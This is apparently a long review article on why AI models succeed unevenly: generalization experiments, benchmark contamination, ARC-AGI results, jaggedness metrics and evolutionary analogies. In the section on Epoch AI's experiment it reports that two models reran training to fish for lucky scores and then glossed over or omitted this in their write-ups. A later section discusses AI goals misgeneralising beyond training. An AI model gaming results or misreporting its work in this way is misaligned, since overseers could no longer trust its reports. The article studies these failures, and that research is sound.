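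|---|---|---|---|
| shift-shift, shift-rotate, rotate-shift | rotate-rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift-rotate, rotate-shift, rotate-rotate | shift-shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift-rotate only | rotate-shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models evidently did the first operation and then finished the way a similar training example did. In the last row, they shifted first, although the prompt asked them to rotate first. The answer was still right because the order doesn't affect the result, and APPLE becomes CCYRN either way.

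Changes in length and format caused similar problems. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters until the reasoning had its usual length. Models trained on only one number of operations failed when given a different number. Inserting a meaningless symbol into the prompt also lowered accuracy, more than deleting or replacing a symbol did.

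Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning of this kind reproduces patterns from the training data. They also prove a bound on the error after a shift, but it doesn't limit the error for combinations absent from training, so the support for their conclusion comes from the experiments. In a repair experiment that supports it well, the models quickly learned to handle the missing combination when about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples showed it.

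In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He adds that the task is mere computation with no choice between approaches, so a model gets no chance to notice that one approach is failing and try another, which is much of what reasoning models do. He also points out that people reason worse outside their own field, and that the paper he is criticizing doesn't compare its model with people.

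The revised paper partly answers the first objection by reporting similar results for models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and for two pretrained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on the letter tasks. The second objection still stands. Another problem, which larger models don't solve, is that two operations allow only four ordered pairs. If variety has anything like the effect here that it has in regression, a network trained on three pairs is unlikely to learn the general rule "carry out whichever operation comes next". The experiment is good evidence about reasoning learned from very uniform examples, but much weaker evidence about models trained on millions of different problems.

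### Learning to combine

Later experiments tested what a model has to practise before it can combine known steps in new ways. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has. The ability carried over to a second task on which the model had never practised combinations, as long as it knew that task's basic steps. They did not see this when they trained by next-token prediction on the same data.

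*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a more limited benefit from reinforcement learning. Its problems are chains of small calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's performance on chains of three to five calculations when its earlier imitation training had included chains of two. When that training had included only single calculations, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation in the chain. The paper notes the tension with Yuan's result. The results may differ because a model that never gets a whole chain right earns no reward to learn from.

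Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found something similar with operations on strings. When they left one operation out of reinforcement learning, practising it alone did not repair the gap, and the model had to practise combinations that used it. Training on combinations taught the single operations just as well as direct practice did. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same asymmetry and recommends that developers train on whole multi-step tasks rather than isolated drills. Combining operations seems to be a skill that training has to cover in its own right, at least in small models.

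Models can also learn this skill unevenly. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) sorted solutions by shape, such as balanced, as in (a + b) × (c − d), or right-heavy, as in a − (b × (c + d)). Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to problems with more numbers and to shapes absent from training, but they mastered shallow, balanced shapes first and stayed unreliable on right-heavy ones.

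New kinds of solution are harder still. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to an accuracy above 69 percent, and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills at once. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had more success with combinations in programming tasks, possibly because separate pieces of a program are easy to join, but it also found almost no success on problems that needed a different kind of solution. That study used a model with 4 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the systems that produced new mathematics in autumn 2026.

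### Keeping every step familiar

A developer can also move some of the combining out of the network. A harness is the program around a language model that decides what text the model sees and carries out its actions. Most harnesses show the model everything that has happened so far, so a long task produces a prompt unlike any in training, even if each step is easy. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness that keeps the long text outside the prompt. The model writes short programs that cut the text into pieces and pass each piece to a fresh copy of the model. Each copy then gets an input of a familiar kind and length, even if the whole task is new.

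The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With this harness, its reward on the long versions rose along with its reward in training. Without a harness, the model often scored higher in training but improved much less on the long versions. With the harness, training also carried over to other subjects. A model trained to sort questions into categories got better at picking out spam, since both tasks involve labelling many short texts and counting the labels.

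The gains shrank when the way of dividing up the problem was also new. On eight harder benchmarks that did not share the structure of the training tasks, training on the short tasks raised a stronger model's average score only from 46.1 to 48.5. The researchers then had another AI system write practice tasks that differed from each benchmark in content but required the same kind of division. Training the model to imitate solutions to these tasks raised its average from 46.1 to 58.5. With the harness, training does not have to cover every length and subject, but it still has to cover the way of dividing up the problem.

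In a further test, the model was given four problems in sequence and had to solve each one to see the next. It solved these problems 97.5 percent of the time when they were given separately, which would give about 90 percent for four in a row if nothing else went wrong, but it completed only 55.2 percent of the sequences. After training on examples in which it passed the remaining problems to a fresh copy of the whole harness, it completed 77.5 percent. Suggesting this approach in the prompt, without this training, lowered the completion rate to 47.2 percent.

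All these methods depend on each step being sound. Dividing a text into a thousand pieces does not help if the model mislabels a third of them, and fluent reasoning can make a wrong step hard to notice, as in the letter tasks.

### Learning from the task at hand

Variety and reasoning prepare a model before it encounters a new task. A model can also learn from the task, most simply through examples in the prompt, but then its performance depends on how good the examples are. When Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian replaced the optimal player's runs with a random player's, the loss on five-step tasks rose from about 3 to about 20 percent. Training on 3,200 tasks had not taught the model to disregard bad demonstrations.

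Test-time training changes a model's parameters for the problem at hand. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied it to ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. For each puzzle, they made small practice problems by hiding one of the example pairs and asking the model to predict it from the others, and they added rotated and mirrored copies. A brief round of gradient descent on these problems adapted the model to that puzzle and substantially raised accuracy. The method works because an ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, which most questions put to a chatbot lack.

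An agent that stays in one environment long enough can collect its own examples. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this with a game in which the player has to cross a frozen lake to reach a goal without falling into holes. Four buttons move the player up, down, left and right, but the direction assigned to each button changes at random from one lake to the next. If three of the four neighbouring squares are holes, even a model that reasons well has a 75 percent chance of falling in on its first move on a new lake.

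The model played four games in a row on lakes with the same buttons, and after each game it wrote a note for its later self. Training scored each game or note by the average reward from that point on,

G_i = (r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_n) / (n − i + 1)

where r_i is the reward in game i and n is the number of games. For a note, the average starts with the next game. A note that records the buttons correctly earns nothing when the model writes it, but it raises the rewards that follow, so training reinforces it.

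During training, success in the first game rose from about 18 to 45 percent, and success in the fourth from 28 to 76 percent. Three games of experience therefore raised the model's success rate by 10 percentage points before training and by 31 afterwards. Tests on larger lakes, with eight games in a row instead of four, showed similar improvements.

The model also improved in two settings it had not trained in: a game of discovering which substances combine, and a simulated computer terminal. Chen and colleagues urge caution about the terminal. The model improved there over repeated attempts at the same task, but it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones. The tasks probably had little to do with one another, so the model can't have gained by carrying knowledge from one to the next. Some of what it learned on the lakes evidently helps elsewhere, but the cause isn't clear.

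An agent trained to adapt can learn a fixed habit instead. Suppose it faces two situations, each with a different best action, and receives a reward of 0.6 for the right action and 0.4 for the wrong one. If the first situation makes up 80 percent of training, always choosing its action earns 0.56 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.6 for choosing the right action every time. Chen and colleagues analysed a very small model of this kind with a penalty on large parameters. When trained on a 60–40 split, the model mostly used the information it had about its situation, but on splits of 70–30 or more uneven, it strongly favoured one action in both situations. A developer who wants a system to adapt therefore has to balance the training tasks so that the system can't do well by always acting the same way.

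### Systems that keep learning after release

In 2026, agents used for long periods learn largely by updating their context. They keep notes, a store of memories or a library of instructions that worked, and add these to later prompts while their parameters stay fixed. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, held a workshop on such "lifelong agents" this year. According to Chen and colleagues, developers have rarely trained models specifically to learn this way, so working systems tend to depend on elaborate hand-built software. Without it, models often act confidently on wrong assumptions about an unfamiliar environment, or lose track of the task after many rounds.

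An agent's own notes can even make it perform worse. In one of Chen's simulations, the agent has to find low-cost routes across a grid, learning the costs as it goes. Before special training, Qwen3.6-27B did better on its first route than on later ones, when its prompt also contained its notes and a partial map. After training, it did better on the later routes. Across three simulated science and engineering problems, the trained model performed nearly as well as the stronger Qwen3.8-Max, though the researchers ran the comparison with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low.

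Updating the parameters after release could store far more than a prompt can hold, but it risks the forgetting that Luo and colleagues measured when they trained a model on one task after another. Researchers have not settled whether a deployed system should change its context, its parameters or both. Whichever it changes, the system needs feedback on its performance. The frozen lake provides this within seconds, when the player moves in an unexpected direction or falls through the ice, but an assistant that drafts a contract may never find out that a clause was wrong.

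## How uneven current systems are, and how this is measured

Bhatia knew exactly which boards the puzzle model had trained on. Outsiders who test a commercial model have no comparable information, so they can't tell how much training on similar tasks contributed to its score.

### What a score leaves open

Test questions and their answers sometimes end up in the training data, a well-known problem called contamination. Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Even moderate contamination inflates a score. If a model can solve 40 percent of a test's problems unaided but has memorised the answers to 30 percent of them, it will score about 58 percent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4).

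Even after removing exact copies of test questions from the training data, a developer can still train on thousands of similar ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to drilling a pupil for one exam. They add that most tests cover only work that is easy to grade.

There is also no agreed scale for how far a task lies from the training data. Ben-David's method trains a classifier to tell training inputs from new ones, but this requires the training inputs, which companies rarely release. Even a good measure of distance might not predict performance. Mészáros's chess network performed well with a third queen and badly with fifteen knights, though neither had occurred in its training. Without an independent measure, people may call a task out of distribution just because the model failed at it, but an explanation based on the result would fit any result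 and can't be used to predict which tasks a model will fail.

Many tests are poor measures of what models can do. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Only 53.4 percent came with any evidence that they measure what they are supposed to, and 16 percent reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models. Another survey Zhu cites found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. A November 2026 report from the evaluation organisation METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), also concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

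### Keeping the answers out of training

A simple precaution is to test a model on problems that appeared after its training data ended. Comparing its results with those on older problems is fair only if the new ones are equally hard. Each new model also has a later cutoff, so the test soon becomes outdated.

Testers can also keep the questions secret. In the ARC Prize competitions, which use visual puzzles, the entrants' programs run on hidden puzzles without internet access, so the puzzles can't leak. A commercial model normally runs on its developer's computers, so testers have to send the questions there and trust the company not to keep them. Even if the questions stay secret, anyone can practise the same type of question by using the published examples or generating more.

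Altering familiar problems, as in the kiwi question and the base-9 sums, shows whether a score depends on the usual wording or rules. Researchers have the most control over what a model can have read when they invent a small world with its own rules, because no text about it exists. However, worlds from the same designers tend to share many features, which a model can learn from the published ones.

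### New problems in a practised domain

All these precautions concern particular questions and answers. Answering a new question in a kind of work the model has practised extensively is very different from doing a kind of work that training left out. Mathematics shows how far a model can get with new problems in a practised domain.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The problem had been unsolved for 167 years, so no model can have recalled the solution. But text about number theory is plentiful, and proof-writing is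 well suited to training with verifiable rewards because a computer can check the proofs.

Even within mathematics, success is uneven. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems. One of the results shows that if every pair of points in a network is joined by a line in one of k colours, the number of points needed to force a triangle of a single colour grows faster than exponentially with k. The mathematician Gowers had not necessarily expected to live to see that problem solved. But in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written a few days after the announcement, Gowers (2026) argues that models are not better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have produced a flood of such results.

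Gowers observes that almost all the most famous problems that models had solved by then were solved with counterexamples. But models had also proved difficult statements, and it is surprisingly hard to define a counterexample. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the claim that "for every N, some odd number above N is not such a sum" by finding an N for which the claim fails. Yet nobody would call Vinogradov's theorem a counterexample, because the difficulty lies in handling the large odd numbers, not in choosing N. Anyone who thinks models are especially good at finding counterexamples therefore needs a better definition and an explanation of why they would be. Three months later, the Riemann hypothesis was settled by a proof.

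Some progress comes from persistently applying a known method. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how rich its rational solutions are. Quanta Magazine reported in November, in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, that AI-assisted searches using a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

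Choosing a fruitful question may be a separate domain from answering one, because no program can score the choice. Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability.

### Rediscovering a training method

AI research combines well-practised work, such as programming, with decisions about what to try and what a disappointing result means. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested whether models could do the whole job. The research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that beats Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had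 seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary with the same title, report that Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain when judged generously, but slowed training considerably. When they compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the gain fell to 15 percent of SDPO's, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

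Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by luck more likely. If ten runs differ only by luck, the best score will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. In its transcript, Fable 5 gave the reason for repeating the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up gave them only a brief mention, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' methods at length, as though those methods were new and useful.

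While the project was under way, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, but it did not acknowledge this. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original paper's score, and Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text. The models therefore faced other obstacles besides coming up with the idea.

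This is a single task, and Epoch AI's summary reports no human attempts under the same conditions. SDPO was also successful enough to be published, unlike many ideas that researchers try. A skilled person with the same 3,000 hours might well have failed to match it too. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a method of this quality, but weaker evidence of how they compare with a typical researcher.

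In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a major conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are a small sample, and authors who already have their own answer may be hard to persuade of a different one, but they know the problem far better than an ordinary reviewer does.

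The two studies seem to disagree about whether agents can carry out an idea, probably because implementing a training method takes more than working code. When an experiment fails, someone has to decide whether the idea or the implementation is at fault, and Fable 5.1 gave up at that stage.

Results are similar for everyday research work. Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65 percent.

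### Puzzles with unstated rules

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems unlike those it has seen. The first two versions use coloured-grid puzzles like the ones Akyürek and colleagues chose for test-time training. The third, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as a move from passive puzzles to interactive environments.

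The best score on the second version's private puzzles rose from 24.03 percent last year to 91.25 percent this year, according to *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results of 4 December (Faisal, 2026). Four teams passed the 85 percent threshold for the competition's main prize.

On the interactive version, the score depends heavily on the program around the model. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Another setup, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

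| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the later ones from Faisal. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of the games, though this doesn't necessarily mean that any one person solves them all. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It represented each game as a compact set of logical rules and created its own shorthand to track the game's state.

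Running the test with the standard harness at the highest reasoning effort cost $26,098, and the 99.9 percent result cost $18,817. Less reasoning per move made the standard test more expensive because the model needed more moves. At medium effort, the model scored 38.6 percent and the test cost $48,090.

An apparent gap in a model's abilities can come from the test set-up. OpenAI had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the overall score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output. The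 standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

Much cheaper systems also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model with 176 billion parameters. It scored 75.56 on the interactive games' public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. For each game, the agent tries short series of actions and records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. These notes remain available when the model's context fills up. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so everything the agent learned about them was in its context and notes.

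These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that current systems can only repeat familiar solutions, but they don't establish that a system can handle any new domain. Published examples have been available since March, and outsiders can't tell how much similar material the companies have trained on. The games are also short and respond immediately to every action.

Longer games give mixed results. In July, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier over repeated playthroughs of the complex board game Earthborne Rangers, but only because they started at a higher level. Epoch AI found no evidence that models had become better at learning from one playthrough to the next. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models initially struggled with the computer game Slay the Spire but within six months were winning over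 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. This improvement is between different models, so it could come from better training rather than better learning during play.

The ARC Prize Foundation plans a fourth version of its ARC-AGI benchmark for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones.

### A number for jaggedness

To say how uneven a model is, one needs a common scale for skills as different as algebra and visual puzzles. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose using the spread of human scores. For task i, let x be the model's score, μ the human average and σ the standard deviation of human scores. Then

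z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats the average person. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one enormous lead does not dominate. The full set of z values is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index,

J = √( (1/N) · Σ (z_i − z̄)² )

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. A model that is equally far above or below people at everything has an index of zero. On this definition, a model is jagged only if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern.

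Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two tasks, the AIME mathematics competition and the first ARC-AGI test. The last row below applies their formula to a model that gets everything right.

| | Mathematics (out of 15) | z | Visual puzzles | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
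| Perfect score | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

Part of the newer model's apparent drop in jaggedness comes from the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to full marks in mathematics, so it had little room to improve there compared with the puzzles. Even a model with perfect scores would count as slightly jagged, because people's scores vary more on the puzzles, relative to the gap between the average human score and full marks.

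The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from strong competitors. If it came from ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the upper limit in mathematics and look more jagged. The choice of tasks matters at least as much, and no list of tasks is neutral. Morris and colleagues use the figures only to illustrate the method.

### One ability or many?

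Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's test results more than a century ago and summarised it as a general factor, a single number that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. If each of K tests has the same correlation r with every other, the share of the variation that one number can capture is

(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

Zhu analysed the scores of 96 configurations of recent models on the same 12 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of 81 percent, and the actual share was 79.4 percent. Other collections give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70 percent, with up to two further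 factors above chance. In people, the share is typically 40 to 60 percent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Models with such a strong general factor can still be very uneven, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, not how their skills compare with people's. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 95 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 in video editing. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.997, so one number describes the differences between the models almost perfectly, yet all three are far better at mathematics than at video editing.

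Part of the general factor reflects progress over time, because later models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5 to about 60 percent, so a substantial general factor remains among models of the same age. It may still reflect similarities in how the models were developed more than a single ability, since, as Krakauer points out, developers train on overlapping text and aim at the same benchmarks.

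Zhu also found no separate ability behind the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. But three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one factor. For the professional benchmarks, the improvement was equivalent to about 4 percent of the variation in scores, and it disappeared with some prediction methods. The remaining differences can still matter to users. In September, GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch AI's overall capability index and led in mathematics, but not in software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

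Krakauer argues that models have become more specialised since reasoning training began. On four benchmarks, the general factor's share was 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64 percent among models released from September 2024 on. But the later group contains only four models, and four models taking four completely unrelated tests would produce a share of around 60 percent by chance alone. Krakauer calls the analysis provisional. The idea is plausible, but the fall to 64 percent is very weak evidence for it.

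### Will it last?

Mitchell expects the unevenness to persist because she attributes it to language models learning by passively predicting text, whereas people seek out information and intervene in the world to see what happens. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends testing it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. If she is right about the cause, fixing individual failures won't remove the unevenness. But her description fits pretraining better than later training, since reinforcement learning trains a model on the consequences of its own actions. The systems that succeed at the ARC-AGI-3 games also run experiments to discover the rules.

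Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models' strengths to grow much faster than their weaknesses shrink. Much of the engineering behind AI has clear measures of success, such as how many tokens a processor handles per second, so Lambert expects models to become superhuman at programming large clusters of processors within a few years. Lambert also thinks it is reasonable to predict that pretraining research will be automated in two to three years. Faster experiments make good ideas more valuable, but in Lambert's view they won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". Valuable superhuman abilities may never extend beyond mathematics and coding.

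Patel (2026) also regards current models as narrow, saying in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. Yet Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because one narrow skill, AI research, can improve all the others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for text and images in general. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those models are now useful in many other fields. Patel argues that if AI becomes good enough at finding such methods, a single year could bring as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

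The argument depends on AI research being checkable in the way mathematics is. Patel discusses an objection from Cindy Wu that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures a system can't exploit. Patel answers that some good measures already exist, such as a model's error on unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also cites a study of public pretraining data from 2019 to 2026, in which most of the improvement came from better filtering and synthetic text, which need no expertise outside machine learning.

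Epoch AI's experiment is a small test of this premise. The two models had a clear numerical target and plenty of computing power, and both used some of that power to rerun the same training to try for a better score by chance. Better measurement, such as repeating the final comparison on fresh runs, can catch this. It is harder to automate the decision to drop an unpromising idea, or to keep going with a good one after several failures. Owen and Bye nevertheless describe progress as exceptionally fast and expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

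## Comparisons with evolution and with human learning

People often explain the strengths and weaknesses of AI systems by comparing training to a more familiar process, such as the evolution of a species or a student's education. We can test such an analogy by identifying four things in each process: the optimiser that makes the changes, the signal that guides it, the environment that produces the signal, and the thing being changed.

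| Process | Optimiser | Signal | Environment | Thing shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a network | gradient descent | error or reward on each example | the training distribution | the network's parameters |
| Evolution | natural selection | surviving offspring | the habitats of past generations | the genome |
| A person's learning | changes in the brain | surprise, pleasure, pain, correction | one lifetime | connections in the brain |

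No two rows match in every column, but an analogy can still support a conclusion that depends only on the columns that do.

### Beetles and beer bottles

Animals choose food, mates and places to live using cues that have predicted good outcomes in the past. When people suddenly change the environment, a cue can stop predicting a good outcome while animals keep responding to it. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (*Ecological and evolutionary traps*, 2002) call this an evolutionary trap.

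In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz described finding male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. They set out four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted beetles. In total, six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the biologists removed it, according to passages quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). Crew reports in *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* that one male stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals, and that a dead male lay nearby, covered in ants.

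Female jewel beetles are large, shiny and golden brown, with small dimples on their wing cases. The bottles were a similar brown and had small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour and the way the bumps reflected light attracted the males. According to Scientific American, wine bottles of a different brown attracted none. This suggests that colour mattered, but the wine bottles presumably lacked the bumps too, and observations of six beetles at one site can't separate the effects of the two cues.

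While the beetles were evolving, practically every large, shiny, golden-brown object on the ground was a female. A male that pursued such objects would have left as many offspring as one with a more exact way of recognising females. This is very close to shortcut learning, as in the skin-cancer network that relied on rulers. In both cases, the shortcut and a more exact rule earned the same signal in the original environment but gave different results in a later one. The comparison depends only on the signal and the environment, so it holds even though selection and gradient descent are different optimisers.

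The false cue can even be more attractive than the real thing. According to Scientific American, Gwynne and Rentz hypothesised that the bottle acts as a "supernormal releaser", browner and shinier than any real female. A network that multiplies a cue by a fixed weight would also respond more strongly to an exaggerated cue, because a cue three times as strong as any in training adds three times as much to the score. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, some aquatic insects lay their eggs on roads and buildings that reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do, and the eggs die. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) point out that in the most severe traps, animals can prefer the option with the worst outcome. The network that read the colour of digits similarly favoured wrong answers when it scored far below chance.

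Responding to familiar cues often works well in new situations. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* gives the example of animals that flee from an unfamiliar predator because it resembles one they know. Cases where familiar cues mislead animals, called traps, attract attention because they are harmful and strange, so we can't use a collection of them to estimate how often familiar cues fail.

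Evolutionary traps differ from shortcut learning in what happens after the failure. Natural selection can eventually remove a harmful response, and some animals learn to avoid a trap, although *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps give an animal only one chance in its life. A network with fixed parameters can't adapt in either way unless its prompt gives it something to learn from. But a developer who notices the failure can retrain the network on suitable examples, whereas a species may die out before it adapts.

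### Reproduction and contraception

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use evolution as an analogy for the goals of AI systems in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured people who left more copies of their genes, and this gave humans desires for things like sex, tasty food and status, which usually led to descendants in the conditions of the time. Many people now use contraception to satisfy the desire for sex without reproducing.

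Many people still want children. Yudkowsky and Soares address this objection in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, by arguing that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, and in the most industrialised regions births per woman fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecules, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would mean parents want healthy children rather than copies of their genes.

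Yudkowsky and Soares infer that training an AI system to be friendly could likewise give it desires that coincide with friendliness only under training conditions. Given new options, the system would pursue something people would no longer recognise as friendly. This would be goal misgeneralisation on a far larger scale than in CoinRun, where the agent ran past the coin.

Human evolution supports the modest conclusion that an optimiser can produce a capable agent that doesn't pursue what the optimiser selected for. CoinRun supports it more directly, since the optimiser there was gradient descent. The stronger conclusion, that an advanced system's goals will probably diverge as far as human goals have, would require evolution and AI training to be alike in more ways.

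*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, focuses on the training signal. The optimist argues that natural selection rewarded the survival of genes without specifying how to achieve it, so it produced whatever drives were easiest to build, whereas developers can specify the right output for billions of inputs. The optimist also thinks selective breeding is a more hopeful comparison than natural selection. The pessimist answers that early humans would also have looked well adapted to reproduction before their circumstances changed.

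A dense signal rules out many wrong solutions, but it can't distinguish between rules that agree on every training example. Every coloured digit had a label, but the network still learned to use colour. The amount of supervision therefore matters less than whether it covers cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different behaviour.

### Does each generation start again?

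In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) had already objected to this use of evolution, arguing that selection acts on genomes, while most of what a person learns is lost at death, apart from what culture passes on, so each new brain learns afresh. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the genome slightly once in that time.

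Pope argues that ancestral and modern people are separate training runs, since nobody alive today was trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. A child who likes ice cream has eaten it and enjoyed it, so the preference comes from training on ice cream. Pope concludes that human evolution provides no evidence about the worry with AI, which is that one trained system will behave differently when its inputs change.

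This is a strong objection to comparing a person with a finished network. It is much weaker against the beetle comparison, assuming that a male's response to females is largely inborn, because then no male had to learn to find bottles attractive. People also inherit a taste for sugar, which selection shaped long before some of the foods they now eat existed.

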